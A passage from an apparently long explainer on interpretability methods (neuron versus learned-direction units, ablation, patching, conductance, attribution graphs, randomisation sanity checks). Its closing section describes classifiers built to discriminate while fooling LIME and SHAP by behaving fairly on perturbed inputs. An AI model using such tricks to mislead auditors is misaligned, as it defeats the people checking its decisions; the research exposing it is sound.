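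Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job and gradually takes on related ones. One language-model neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". But a long enough chain could connect almost anything. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in random combinations of neurons about as often as in real neurons, so a count of readable neurons means little without that comparison. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, does include random directions as a baseline.

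In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Based on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning, and he puts the figure for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, at roughly 90%. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the newer figure counts neuron poles rather than neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles, each with one meaning.

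A high share of poles with a single meaning helps someone who wants to read the network, but it doesn't rule out superposition. We built the network in the three-property example to use superposition, yet three of its four poles have a single meaning. When one property is present at a time, neuron 2 is positive only for property 2 and negative only for property 3. Neuron 1 is positive only for property 1 but negative for both of the others.

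Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons are sparse: only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes their test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its neuron blocks, known as experts. Setting all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

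inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous author, then asked how many neurons other models need to stay within the same 2.9%. The test covered 23 open models, with sizes from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, yet someone who wants to account for a single token has many more neurons to read. Neither figure says how easy those neurons are to understand.

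Even a correct description of every neuron might not be enough. Nanda worries that two neurons with harmless descriptions could do something harmful in combination. Learned directions have the same problem because they also act together.

Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test in each case. If researchers find a neuron that seems to represent a concept, the next step is to check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information. If they find a direction spread over many neurons, they can check whether a few of those neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. This is more work than choosing one unit in advance, but the evidence so far gives no good reason to expect the same answer for every model, layer and behaviour.

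### Training with sparse weights

Another response is to train networks that are easier to interpret from the start. Barez and colleagues say that ordinary architectures permit superposition, so a different design could limit it. One way is to force most of a network's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Arora and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who train models to have sparse circuits directly.

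The three-property example shows how fewer connections can help. Two of its three directions use both neurons. If we allow each property only one nonzero weight, it has to use a single neuron, and the available directions of length 1 are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two neurons can still hold up to four properties, but each pole now has exactly one meaning, so a person can read the properties directly from the neurons.

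Some interference remains, because two properties on opposite poles of the same neuron cancel out if they occur together. This arrangement can also hold only four properties, whereas overlapping directions could hold more, but with more interference. A network under this kind of constraint may therefore need more neurons to do the same work.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this approach needs no second network, so there is no reconstruction error and no doubt about whether the units belong to the model. But it only works for models trained this way. For a model already in use, researchers still have to choose between its neurons and directions learned afterwards.

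## The case that both families use one technique

Once researchers have chosen their internal units, whether neurons or learned directions, they can estimate how much each one contributed to an output. The methods for doing this closely resemble those for scoring pixels and words, and Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that they are the same. Both families use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation, and differ mainly in whether they apply them to input features or internal units.

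Zhang and colleagues treat both kinds of explanation as the single problem of finding a function that scores each part of whatever produced a given output f(x). The parts can be the input features x1, …, xd or the model's components c1, …, cm. Their main evidence is a table that sorts published methods by technique and by the kind of part they score. It puts occlusion in the same row as several methods that alter internal nodes.

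If both families use one technique, the known problems with input scores should also affect node scores. For example, the choice of baseline should matter, and different methods should disagree when parts interact. We can check some of this on the small network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x1) and y = 4·h1 + h2.

### Ablation and activation patching

Occlusion replaces an input feature and measures the drop in the output. Ablation does the same to a node:

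score of node j = f(x) − f(x with node j's activation replaced)

At the input (1,1), setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting h2 to zero lowers it by 1. These scores add up to the output of 5, while the occlusion scores for x1 and x2, which are 5 and 4, add up to 9. The part of the output that requires both inputs passes through a single node, so ablation counts it only once.

The baseline matters here too. Some researchers replace an activation with its average instead of with zero. Over the four possible inputs, h1 averages 0.25 and h2 averages 0.5, so this gives scores of 3 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 1. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that ablation pushes activations away from their usual values rather than really removing a component. Similarly, a grey square turns a photograph into an unusual picture.

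Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. It involves three runs of the network. The clean run uses the input of interest, and the researcher stores the activations. The corrupted run uses an input altered to change the output. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one node set to its stored value from the clean run. If this restores the original output, the node carried the information that the alteration removed.

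Suppose the clean input is (1,1) and the corrupted input is (1,0):

| Run | Input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Corrupted | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patched, with h1 restored | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Patched, with h2 restored | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring h1 recovers all of the lost 4, while restoring h2 changes nothing because h2 was 1 in both runs. With (0,1) as the corrupted input, both neurons would be off, and restoring them would recover 4 and 1. The corrupted input therefore works as a baseline, and researchers choose it to isolate one behaviour. For example, to find the nodes that track whether a subject is singular or plural, they can change only the word "parents" to "parent" in a sentence.

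Activation patching needs a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass:

score of node j ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the output with respect to node j, in the corrupted run

This is exact for h1 and h2 because the output is a weighted sum of them. In deeper networks it can fail the way a gradient map does. If a later ReLU outputs zero in the corrupted run, the gradient through it is zero, even if restoring the node would switch that ReLU on.

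Researchers can also patch the connections between nodes, so that a restored activation reaches only some of the later nodes. This method, called path patching, helps them find circuits, the subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour.

### Neuron Shapley

Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could arrive. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, do the same for nodes:

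φj = average over all orders of [ V(nodes before j, plus j) − V(nodes before j) ]

Here V(S) measures how well the network performs when the nodes in S work normally and all the others are fixed at their average output. V can be the network's accuracy on a whole dataset, so the result can be a global explanation.

Ghorbani and Zou applied this to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 convolutional channels. They couldn't try every order, so they sampled orders at random and skipped the steps at which too few channels were working for the network to classify anything. They also used most of their samples on channels that might be among the 100 most important.

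Disabling the 10 channels with the highest scores reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Disabling 20 random channels had no effect. When Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a single class as V, they found channels that were critical for that class but not for others. One of the critical channels for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes.

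This is strong evidence that the scores identify channels essential to the network. But many of the top channels were in early layers, where damage can spread to every later layer. A channel may therefore score high because many later nodes depend on it, regardless of what it detects.

Ghorbani and Zou also considered a simpler approach, which is to treat the neurons in one layer as if they were the network's inputs and apply an input-scoring method to them. They rejected it because it ignores interactions with neurons in other layers. Input features don't feed into one another inside the network, but nodes do. Suppose we add a neuron r to the small network that copies h1, and let the output read r instead of h1:

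y = 4·r + h2

The network computes the same function as before. Ablating h1 still lowers the output at (1,1) by 4, and so does ablating r. With zero as the replacement value, their Shapley values are 2 each, because neither contributes anything without the other. So h1's score drops from 4 to 2, although h1 does what it did before. A method that scores each layer separately would give 4 to h1 and 4 to r in the next layer. Both answers are reasonable, but anyone scoring nodes has to choose between them, a choice that does not arise for input features.

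### COAR

LIME removes random parts of the input, records the outputs and fits a linear function to them. COAR (component attribution via regression), a method by Shah and colleagues, does this with components:

f(x with the components in C ablated) ≈ b + sum of wj over the components not in C

The coefficient wj is the score of component j. Unlike LIME, COAR ablates the same fraction of the components every time and doesn't give more weight to copies closer to the original.

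Shah and colleagues tried the technique on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters. They explained the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They ablated 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the filters, and fitted the coefficients for each image to the results. Then they used the coefficients to predict the effect of ablating new random sets. The correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. Ablating the filters one at a time and adding up the effects gave a correlation of only 0.34.

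The improvement is large, and it is impressive that a simple sum works at all when later filters depend on earlier ones. Still, a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the margin. COAR also had an advantage in this test because Shah and colleagues fitted it to ablations of the same kind and size.

The scores can also guide edits to the network. Ablating eight filters reduced its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy. Input scores don't allow this kind of edit, because changing an input affects only the output for that input, while ablating a filter changes how the network processes every input.

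For the small network at (1,1), with zero as the replacement value, the paired methods give these scores:

| Technique | Scores for x1 and x2 | Scores for h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one part at a time | Occlusion: 5, 4 | Ablation: 4, 1 |
| Gradient | Gradient map: 5, 4 | Attribution patching: 4, 1 |
| Average over all orders | Shapley values: 3, 2 | Neuron Shapley: 4, 1 |
| Linear fit to random removals | LIME: from 3, 2 to 5, 4 | COAR: 4, 1 |

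The methods disagree about the inputs because x1 and x2 interact, but they agree about the nodes because that interaction happens inside h1 and the output only adds up the results. When we added r, the methods disagreed about the nodes too. In both columns, the disagreements come from interactions between parts, as the unified view predicts.

Han and colleagues showed that eight input-scoring methods all fit a linear function to the model near an input. Zhang and colleagues later suggested that methods that score components may do something similar, using a linear function of the components instead of the inputs. COAR clearly does this, but it is still a hypothesis for component methods in general.

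### Splitting integrated gradients by hidden unit

The closest link between the two families comes from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Every effect of x1 on the output passes through the hidden neurons. The chain rule of calculus therefore lets us write the gradient as a sum with one term for each neuron:

∂f/∂xi = Σ (∂f/∂hj) × (∂hj/∂xi), summed over the neurons j in a layer

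Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, put this sum into the formula for integrated gradients and keep the terms separate. They call each one a conductance:

conductance of hj for input i = (xi − x′i) × ∫ (∂f/∂hj) × (∂hj/∂xi) dα, with α going from 0 to 1

Here x′ is the baseline, and the derivatives are taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

For the small network with a baseline of (0,0), h1 is zero for the first half of the path, so its slope with respect to either input is also zero. In the second half, that slope is 1, and the output rises by 4 for each unit of h1. The product, 4 × 1, applies for half the path and averages to 2 over the whole path, so h1's conductance is 2 for each input. The slope of h2 with respect to x1 is 1 along the whole path, and h2 doesn't depend on x2, so its conductances are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

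| | x1 | x2 | Node score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature score | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The columns add up to (3,2), the integrated gradients scores for the inputs, and the rows add up to (4,1), the scores for the nodes. Both sets of scores divide the same output of 5. The best argument that input scores and node scores are one technique is that a single calculation produces both.

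The row totals are themselves integrated gradients. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that a node's total conductance equals its integrated gradient when we treat the hidden layer as the input and integrate along the path its activations follow. This path need not be straight. In the small network, h2 rises to 0.5 while h1 stays at zero, and then both rise to 1. The equivalence made the method easier to run with standard software. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses it to find the important neurons in a cross-encoder, a search-engine model that reads a query and a document together and scores how well they match.

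How well conductance works depends on the test. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 photographs and, for each one, ablated the ten GoogLeNet channels with the highest conductance, one at a time. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drops in the output. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gave a higher correlation, 0.92, although they point out that ablating channels one at a time favours that method. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about twice as many channels to destroy Inception-v3's accuracy when they ranked channels by conductance as when they ranked them by Shapley value. In tests by Shah and colleagues, conductance poorly predicted the effect of removing random sets of filters.

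As with input scores, the ranking of methods depends on the kind of change used in the evaluation. The results also show that a method that works well for inputs won't necessarily work well for nodes, even when the same mathematics applies to both.

### Methods that combine nodes and inputs

A heatmap for a bird may highlight its head without showing whether the network used the colour of the head or its shape. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, address this by making a separate heatmap for each channel. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and passes it back through the network in shares. The new step is to block every share that doesn't go through the chosen channels:

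share passed from node j to part i = (zij / zj) × Rj if node j is among the chosen nodes, and 0 otherwise

Here zij is the amount part i sent to node j, zj is the total node j received, and Rj is node j's share of the output.

If we again ignore biases, choosing h1 in the small network gives heatmap values of (2,2), and choosing h2 gives (1,0). These are the rows of the conductance table. The values in each heatmap add up to that channel's total contribution.

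Achtibat and colleagues show what a channel represents by displaying the images in which it contributed most to a prediction, instead of the images that activated it most. They applied this to a picture that the network had classified as a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. An ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. Separate heatmaps for individual channels showed a red spot and black eyes at the head, and dots on the body, with the dots contributing most. The researchers named these channels by interpreting the example images, so the names can be wrong in the same ways as other descriptions of units.

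Achtibat and colleagues also asked people to judge from explanations whether a black border around images influenced a classifier. Each explanation method had 25 participants. With Concept Relevance Propagation, participants recognised the influence 89% of the time when it was present and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time when it was absent. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 75% and 53%. The participants already knew what fault to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have noticed the border on their own.

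*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a visualisation tool that works with whole classes of images. For every photograph in a class, the tool records which channels in each layer activate most strongly and which channels in the previous layer send the most to each channel. It then counts how often each channel and connection appears, builds a graph from the counts, and uses a version of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to select the most important channels.

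The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, includes a channel that seems to detect hands holding a fish and receives input from channels for scales and people. InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, but it apparently relies partly on the people holding them. A heatmap of one photograph might have highlighted the hands, but the graph shows that the association is common across photographs of tench.

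Summit only partly connects the two families because it doesn't score pixels. It also selects channels by how strongly they activate and what they send to the next layer, without measuring how much the "tench" score would fall if a channel were removed. The graph is therefore better evidence of what the network detects in these photographs than of what its recognition of the fish depends on.

### An attribution graph from Dallas to Austin

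Anthropic's attribution graphs connect the words of a prompt to a language model's answer through many layers of learned directions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build them from a cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction of the model's neuron blocks. Each graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active learned directions, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

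The weight of an edge from node s to node t is

A = (activation of s) × (slope of t's input with respect to s)

Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention fixed at the values it takes on the prompt, so that the direct effect of one node on another is linear. The edges into a node then add up to the total input it receives, apart from any constant bias. At (1,1) the small network would have edges of 1 from x1 to h1, from x2 to h1 and from x1 to h2. Its edges to the output would be 4 from h1 and 1 from h2, which are the ablation scores.

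A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the full graph explained.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer.

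The graph has two main paths. In one, directions for Dallas activate directions for Texas. In the other, directions for the word "capital" activate a group of directions that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The paths meet at directions that make the model more likely to say "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut that operates alongside these paths.

The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas directions weakened the Texas directions but had little effect on the directions for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the directions for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas directions with California directions from a similar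 prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The last result is particularly convincing because the graph predicted a specific new answer, and the model gave it. A heatmap over the prompt might have highlighted "capital" and "Dallas", but it couldn't have shown that the model represented Texas, since the word isn't in the prompt.

This was one of the successful cases, however. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers also simplified the published diagrams by grouping related directions by hand.

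The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some words and not others. In one example, the model had to complete an acronym that already began with N for an invented organisation, the "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which the method holds fixed. A word with a weak connection in the graph may therefore still matter, and the simplest way to check is to delete it and run the model again.

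### Opposing views

Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that the research communities have done well separately and should continue that way. Researchers who score inputs can compare their work with models that are interpretable by design, while those who score components can compare theirs with pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network to make it smaller. Zhang and colleagues accept that separate fields make such comparisons easier, but think that a shared view suggests new research. For example, researchers have used second derivatives to measure how pairs of input features interact, but the equivalent for components is one of the empty cells in their table.

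This seems a fair reply. An empty cell may be an opportunity nobody has thought of, but the method may also be missing because it doesn't work well on that kind of part.

A common way to sort the methods separates those that work on any model from those that need access to its internals. Zhang and colleagues object that this distinction can't apply to all kinds of attribution, because scoring a model's components always requires access to them. They are right, but this requirement is also a real difference between the families, since an outsider can apply occlusion to a bank's loan model but not ablation or activation patching.

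Zhang and colleagues also concede that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, fit none of their three techniques. They say the scheme covers most representative methods, which is reasonable for methods that score a given set of parts. But a sparse autoencoder is used to find the parts, and people scoring inputs don't usually need to train a second network to do that.

The last objection concerns the word "attribution." Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that research communities give it different meanings because the communities have different histories and methods. Zhang and colleagues consider this compatible with their view, since communities can use one technique for different purposes.

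### What a node responds to

The unified view works well for scores that measure what a node contributes to an output, since each one in this comparison has a counterpart among the input scores. Methods that describe what a node responds to, such as feature visualisation, Network Dissection and written descriptions of neurons, have no exact counterpart among the input scores and don't appear in the table by Zhang and colleagues.

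People already know what an input feature is. A doctor who reads that "headache" was evidence for flu knows what a headache is, but if she reads that channel 187 contributed 4, she learns nothing about the patient until someone finds out what makes channel 187 activate.

It might seem that we can find this out by scoring the inputs for their effect on the node, which the conductance table does in part. But such scores don't determine what the node computes. Suppose we replace h1 with a neuron that takes the average of the inputs:

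h1 = (x1 + x2)/2

At (1,1) this neuron also has an activation of 1, and the output is still 5. With a baseline of (0,0), its conductances are 2 for x1 and 2 for x2, so the whole table is the same as before. But the two networks differ at (1,0), where the original outputs 1 and the new one outputs 3. The descriptions "active only when both inputs are on" and "the average of the inputs" show this difference, but the scores at (1,1) don't.

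Occlusion would give different scores for these two networks, since it runs them on (1,0) and (0,1). With more inputs, though, it would also miss many combinations. Computing scores for every possible input is feasible only for very small networks, and even then someone would have to turn the scores into a description.

The same mathematics appears in some methods for finding out what a node responds to. Activation maximisation follows the gradient of a node's activation with respect to the pixels, which is the calculation used to make a gradient map. But it produces a picture that someone has to interpret, whereas a gradient map gives a set of scores. Network Dissection compares activations with human-labelled concepts, which is unnecessary for input features whose meaning we already know.

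The two parts of node summarising can also give different impressions of the same node. When Dhamdhere and colleagues compared activations with the effects of ablation, the correlation was only 0.07, so how strongly a channel responded was almost no guide to how much the output depended on it. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all activated on buttons and keys. In a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of the class "remote control", while the one for keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, it was nearly the other way round. Both the activations and the scores were needed to show that channels responding to similar things had opposite effects on the output.

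## Whether explanations depend on what the model learned

The methods for scoring inputs and describing units also produce results for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and those results can look sensible. If the result for the trained network looks the same, it contains no information about what training added, and an engineer can't use it to find out what the model got wrong.

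Someone can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. For example, a company could build a model that makes harmful decisions but whose explanations look harmless. A good explanation should therefore change when we remove what the model learned, and it should be hard to fake.

### Saliency maps for random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two methods to remove what image classifiers had learned and compared the saliency maps before and after.

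In the first test, they replaced the weights with random numbers. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the input, computing a new map after each step. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels. It got more than 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than guessing on new ones. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised can't have explained anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

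The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which also computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps hardly changed on any of the networks, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. When the labels were random, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

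The maps that failed look a lot like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained convolutional network can produce edges. In a network with one random 3×3 filter followed by a ReLU, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the ReLUs around it are above zero. This pattern is constant in a uniform region but changes along an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. Someone asking why a network answered "bird" will probably find the outline of a bird convincing, whether or not the network has learned what a bird is.

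Integrated gradients had mixed results, as did gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The multiplication explains much of this, because black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape.

But the signs of the scores did change. Suppose three pixels score (3, −2, 0) before randomisation and (−3, 2, 0) after. A heatmap of absolute values looks the same both times, although the two explanations are opposite. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute value, the maps stayed similar, but when they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

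Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but for Inception v3 it scored close to guided backpropagation on one of their measures, the structural similarity of the maps.

### The dispute over the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the pictures used. If a picture has a single object in the middle, maps for very different networks may all highlight it because there is little else to respond to. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.

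On these pictures, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that the network had learned to name, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods therefore passed, and according to the paper, this kind of test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

I think this shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, which the original results had made doubtful. Those results still stand for ordinary photographs, whose maps hardly changed when the whole network was random. Anyone planning to use a method should run the test on the kind of picture they want to explain. With the two-object pictures, we also know roughly which area a correct map should highlight, whereas the original tests only check whether the map changes.

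This limit matters because a map can change and still be wrong. Suppose we explain the small network by giving x1 the output weight of h1 and x2 the output weight of h2, so that the scores are (4,1) for every input. These scores change if we randomise the weights, so the method passes the test, but they have nothing to do with how the output depends on x1 and x2.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, but researchers sometimes conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own image classifier, found that the maps changed a lot, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test also may not help in choosing between methods. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed full randomisation of a simple network.

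### Shifting the input

An explanation can also have the opposite fault and change when nothing important about the model has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test for this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). The test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it out. The network still gives the same output for each picture, and only the numbers that represent black and white have changed, so the explanations should stay the same.

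For the small network, we can subtract 1 from both inputs, so that "off" is −1 and "on" is 0. The neurons become h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + 1). With both inputs on, the scores are:

| | "On" is 1 | "On" is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Gradient × input | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline "both off" | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

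Gradient × input fails because it multiplies the gradient by an input whose zero point is arbitrary. Integrated gradients fails if the user leaves the baseline at (0,0), which used to mean "both off" and now means "both on", but it passes if the baseline moves with the inputs. This is a reason to choose a baseline by its meaning rather than its numerical value, but hardly a reason to abandon the method.

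Guided backpropagation passes this test because the shift changes neither the gradients nor which ReLUs are active. A method can therefore be stable under a harmless change and still give much the same explanations after someone replaces all the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to internal units in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models. They randomised every weight in some copies. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and randomised the rest.

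For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 learned directions and had a language model write a label for each. The language model then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the direction. If directions become meaningful only through training, labels for the random models should do badly on this test.

Labels for the random models often did about as well as those for the trained models. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the labels did little better than chance.

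One possible reason is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for. In the earlier three-property example, the activations are a sum of directions:

h = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + z3·d3

If the next layer multiplies this by a random matrix W, the result is

W·h = z1·(W·d1) + z2·(W·d2) + z3·(W·d3)

Each property has a new direction, but the list z is the same and just as sparse, so an autoencoder can find the new directions even though the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

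Heap and colleagues found that directions in trained and random models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models it tended to be lower, which means that many directions responded to only one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write for such a direction and can be completely correct. A high score therefore shows that the label fits the direction, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything.

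### Replies from defenders

Some researchers thought the result was more informative about the scoring than about sparse autoencoders. One commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the paper, argues that directions for single tokens are the easiest to label, and that all three examples sampled from a random model in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another would "strongly bet" that directions from random networks are much worse than those from real language models.

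The thread also quotes a control from Anthropic's 2023 work, in which researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token directions. They also found directions that activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and they couldn't find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the tokens alone could explain.

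Heap and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier work found a clear difference in scores between trained and random one-layer models. Their own smallest models also showed a gap, which narrowed as the models grew. They cite another study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. They suggest chess is different because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare, whereas most words are.

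The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may contain more than their autoencoders find in random ones, and their measurement of token spread supports the defenders' point about single tokens. But if the usual scores reward trivial directions, as the defenders argue, a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found interesting ones. Researchers need other evidence, such as a comparison of only the directions that respond to many different tokens.

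### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so what it learned also needs checking. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, the learned directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the weights that determine when each direction activates stayed random, but the activation thresholds were still trained. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change only as long as their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed at or above 0.8.

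The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. The editing score measures whether changing the directions for "Paris" can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Editing score |
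|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | about 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | about 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random activation weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The labels for the soft-frozen directions also scored 0.88 for accuracy, nearly as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful directions.

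The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In this model's activations, which are lists of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move a soft-frozen direction a long way towards something useful. The versions with completely random parts are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table, but still surprisingly well. With random directions, the autoencoder's single most useful entry detected concepts such as a person's profession as well as in the fully trained version, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both in one comparison.

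A test on artificial data supports the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues made activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

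Some scores are misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked the scores in SAEBench, a standard set of tests, while autoencoders were training. When the tests removed the 500 most relevant directions, two scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. One is supposed to measure how well removing directions corrects a biased classifier, and the other how well it affects one class without damaging the rest. Chanin recommends dropping both. The most reliable score was based on whether a few directions were enough to detect a concept, across 113 datasets, but even this score did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

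### Faking an explanation

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested deliberate deception, which none of the earlier tests involved. They built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender on real records, while LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless features. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

Many of the altered copies that both methods rely on look nothing like a real record. The model's decisions on such copies don't affect any real person, so a dishonest developer can make them look fair while the model discriminates against real people. An auditor who sees only the explanations would have no reason to suspect this, but comparing the model's decisions for different groups of real people could still reveal it.

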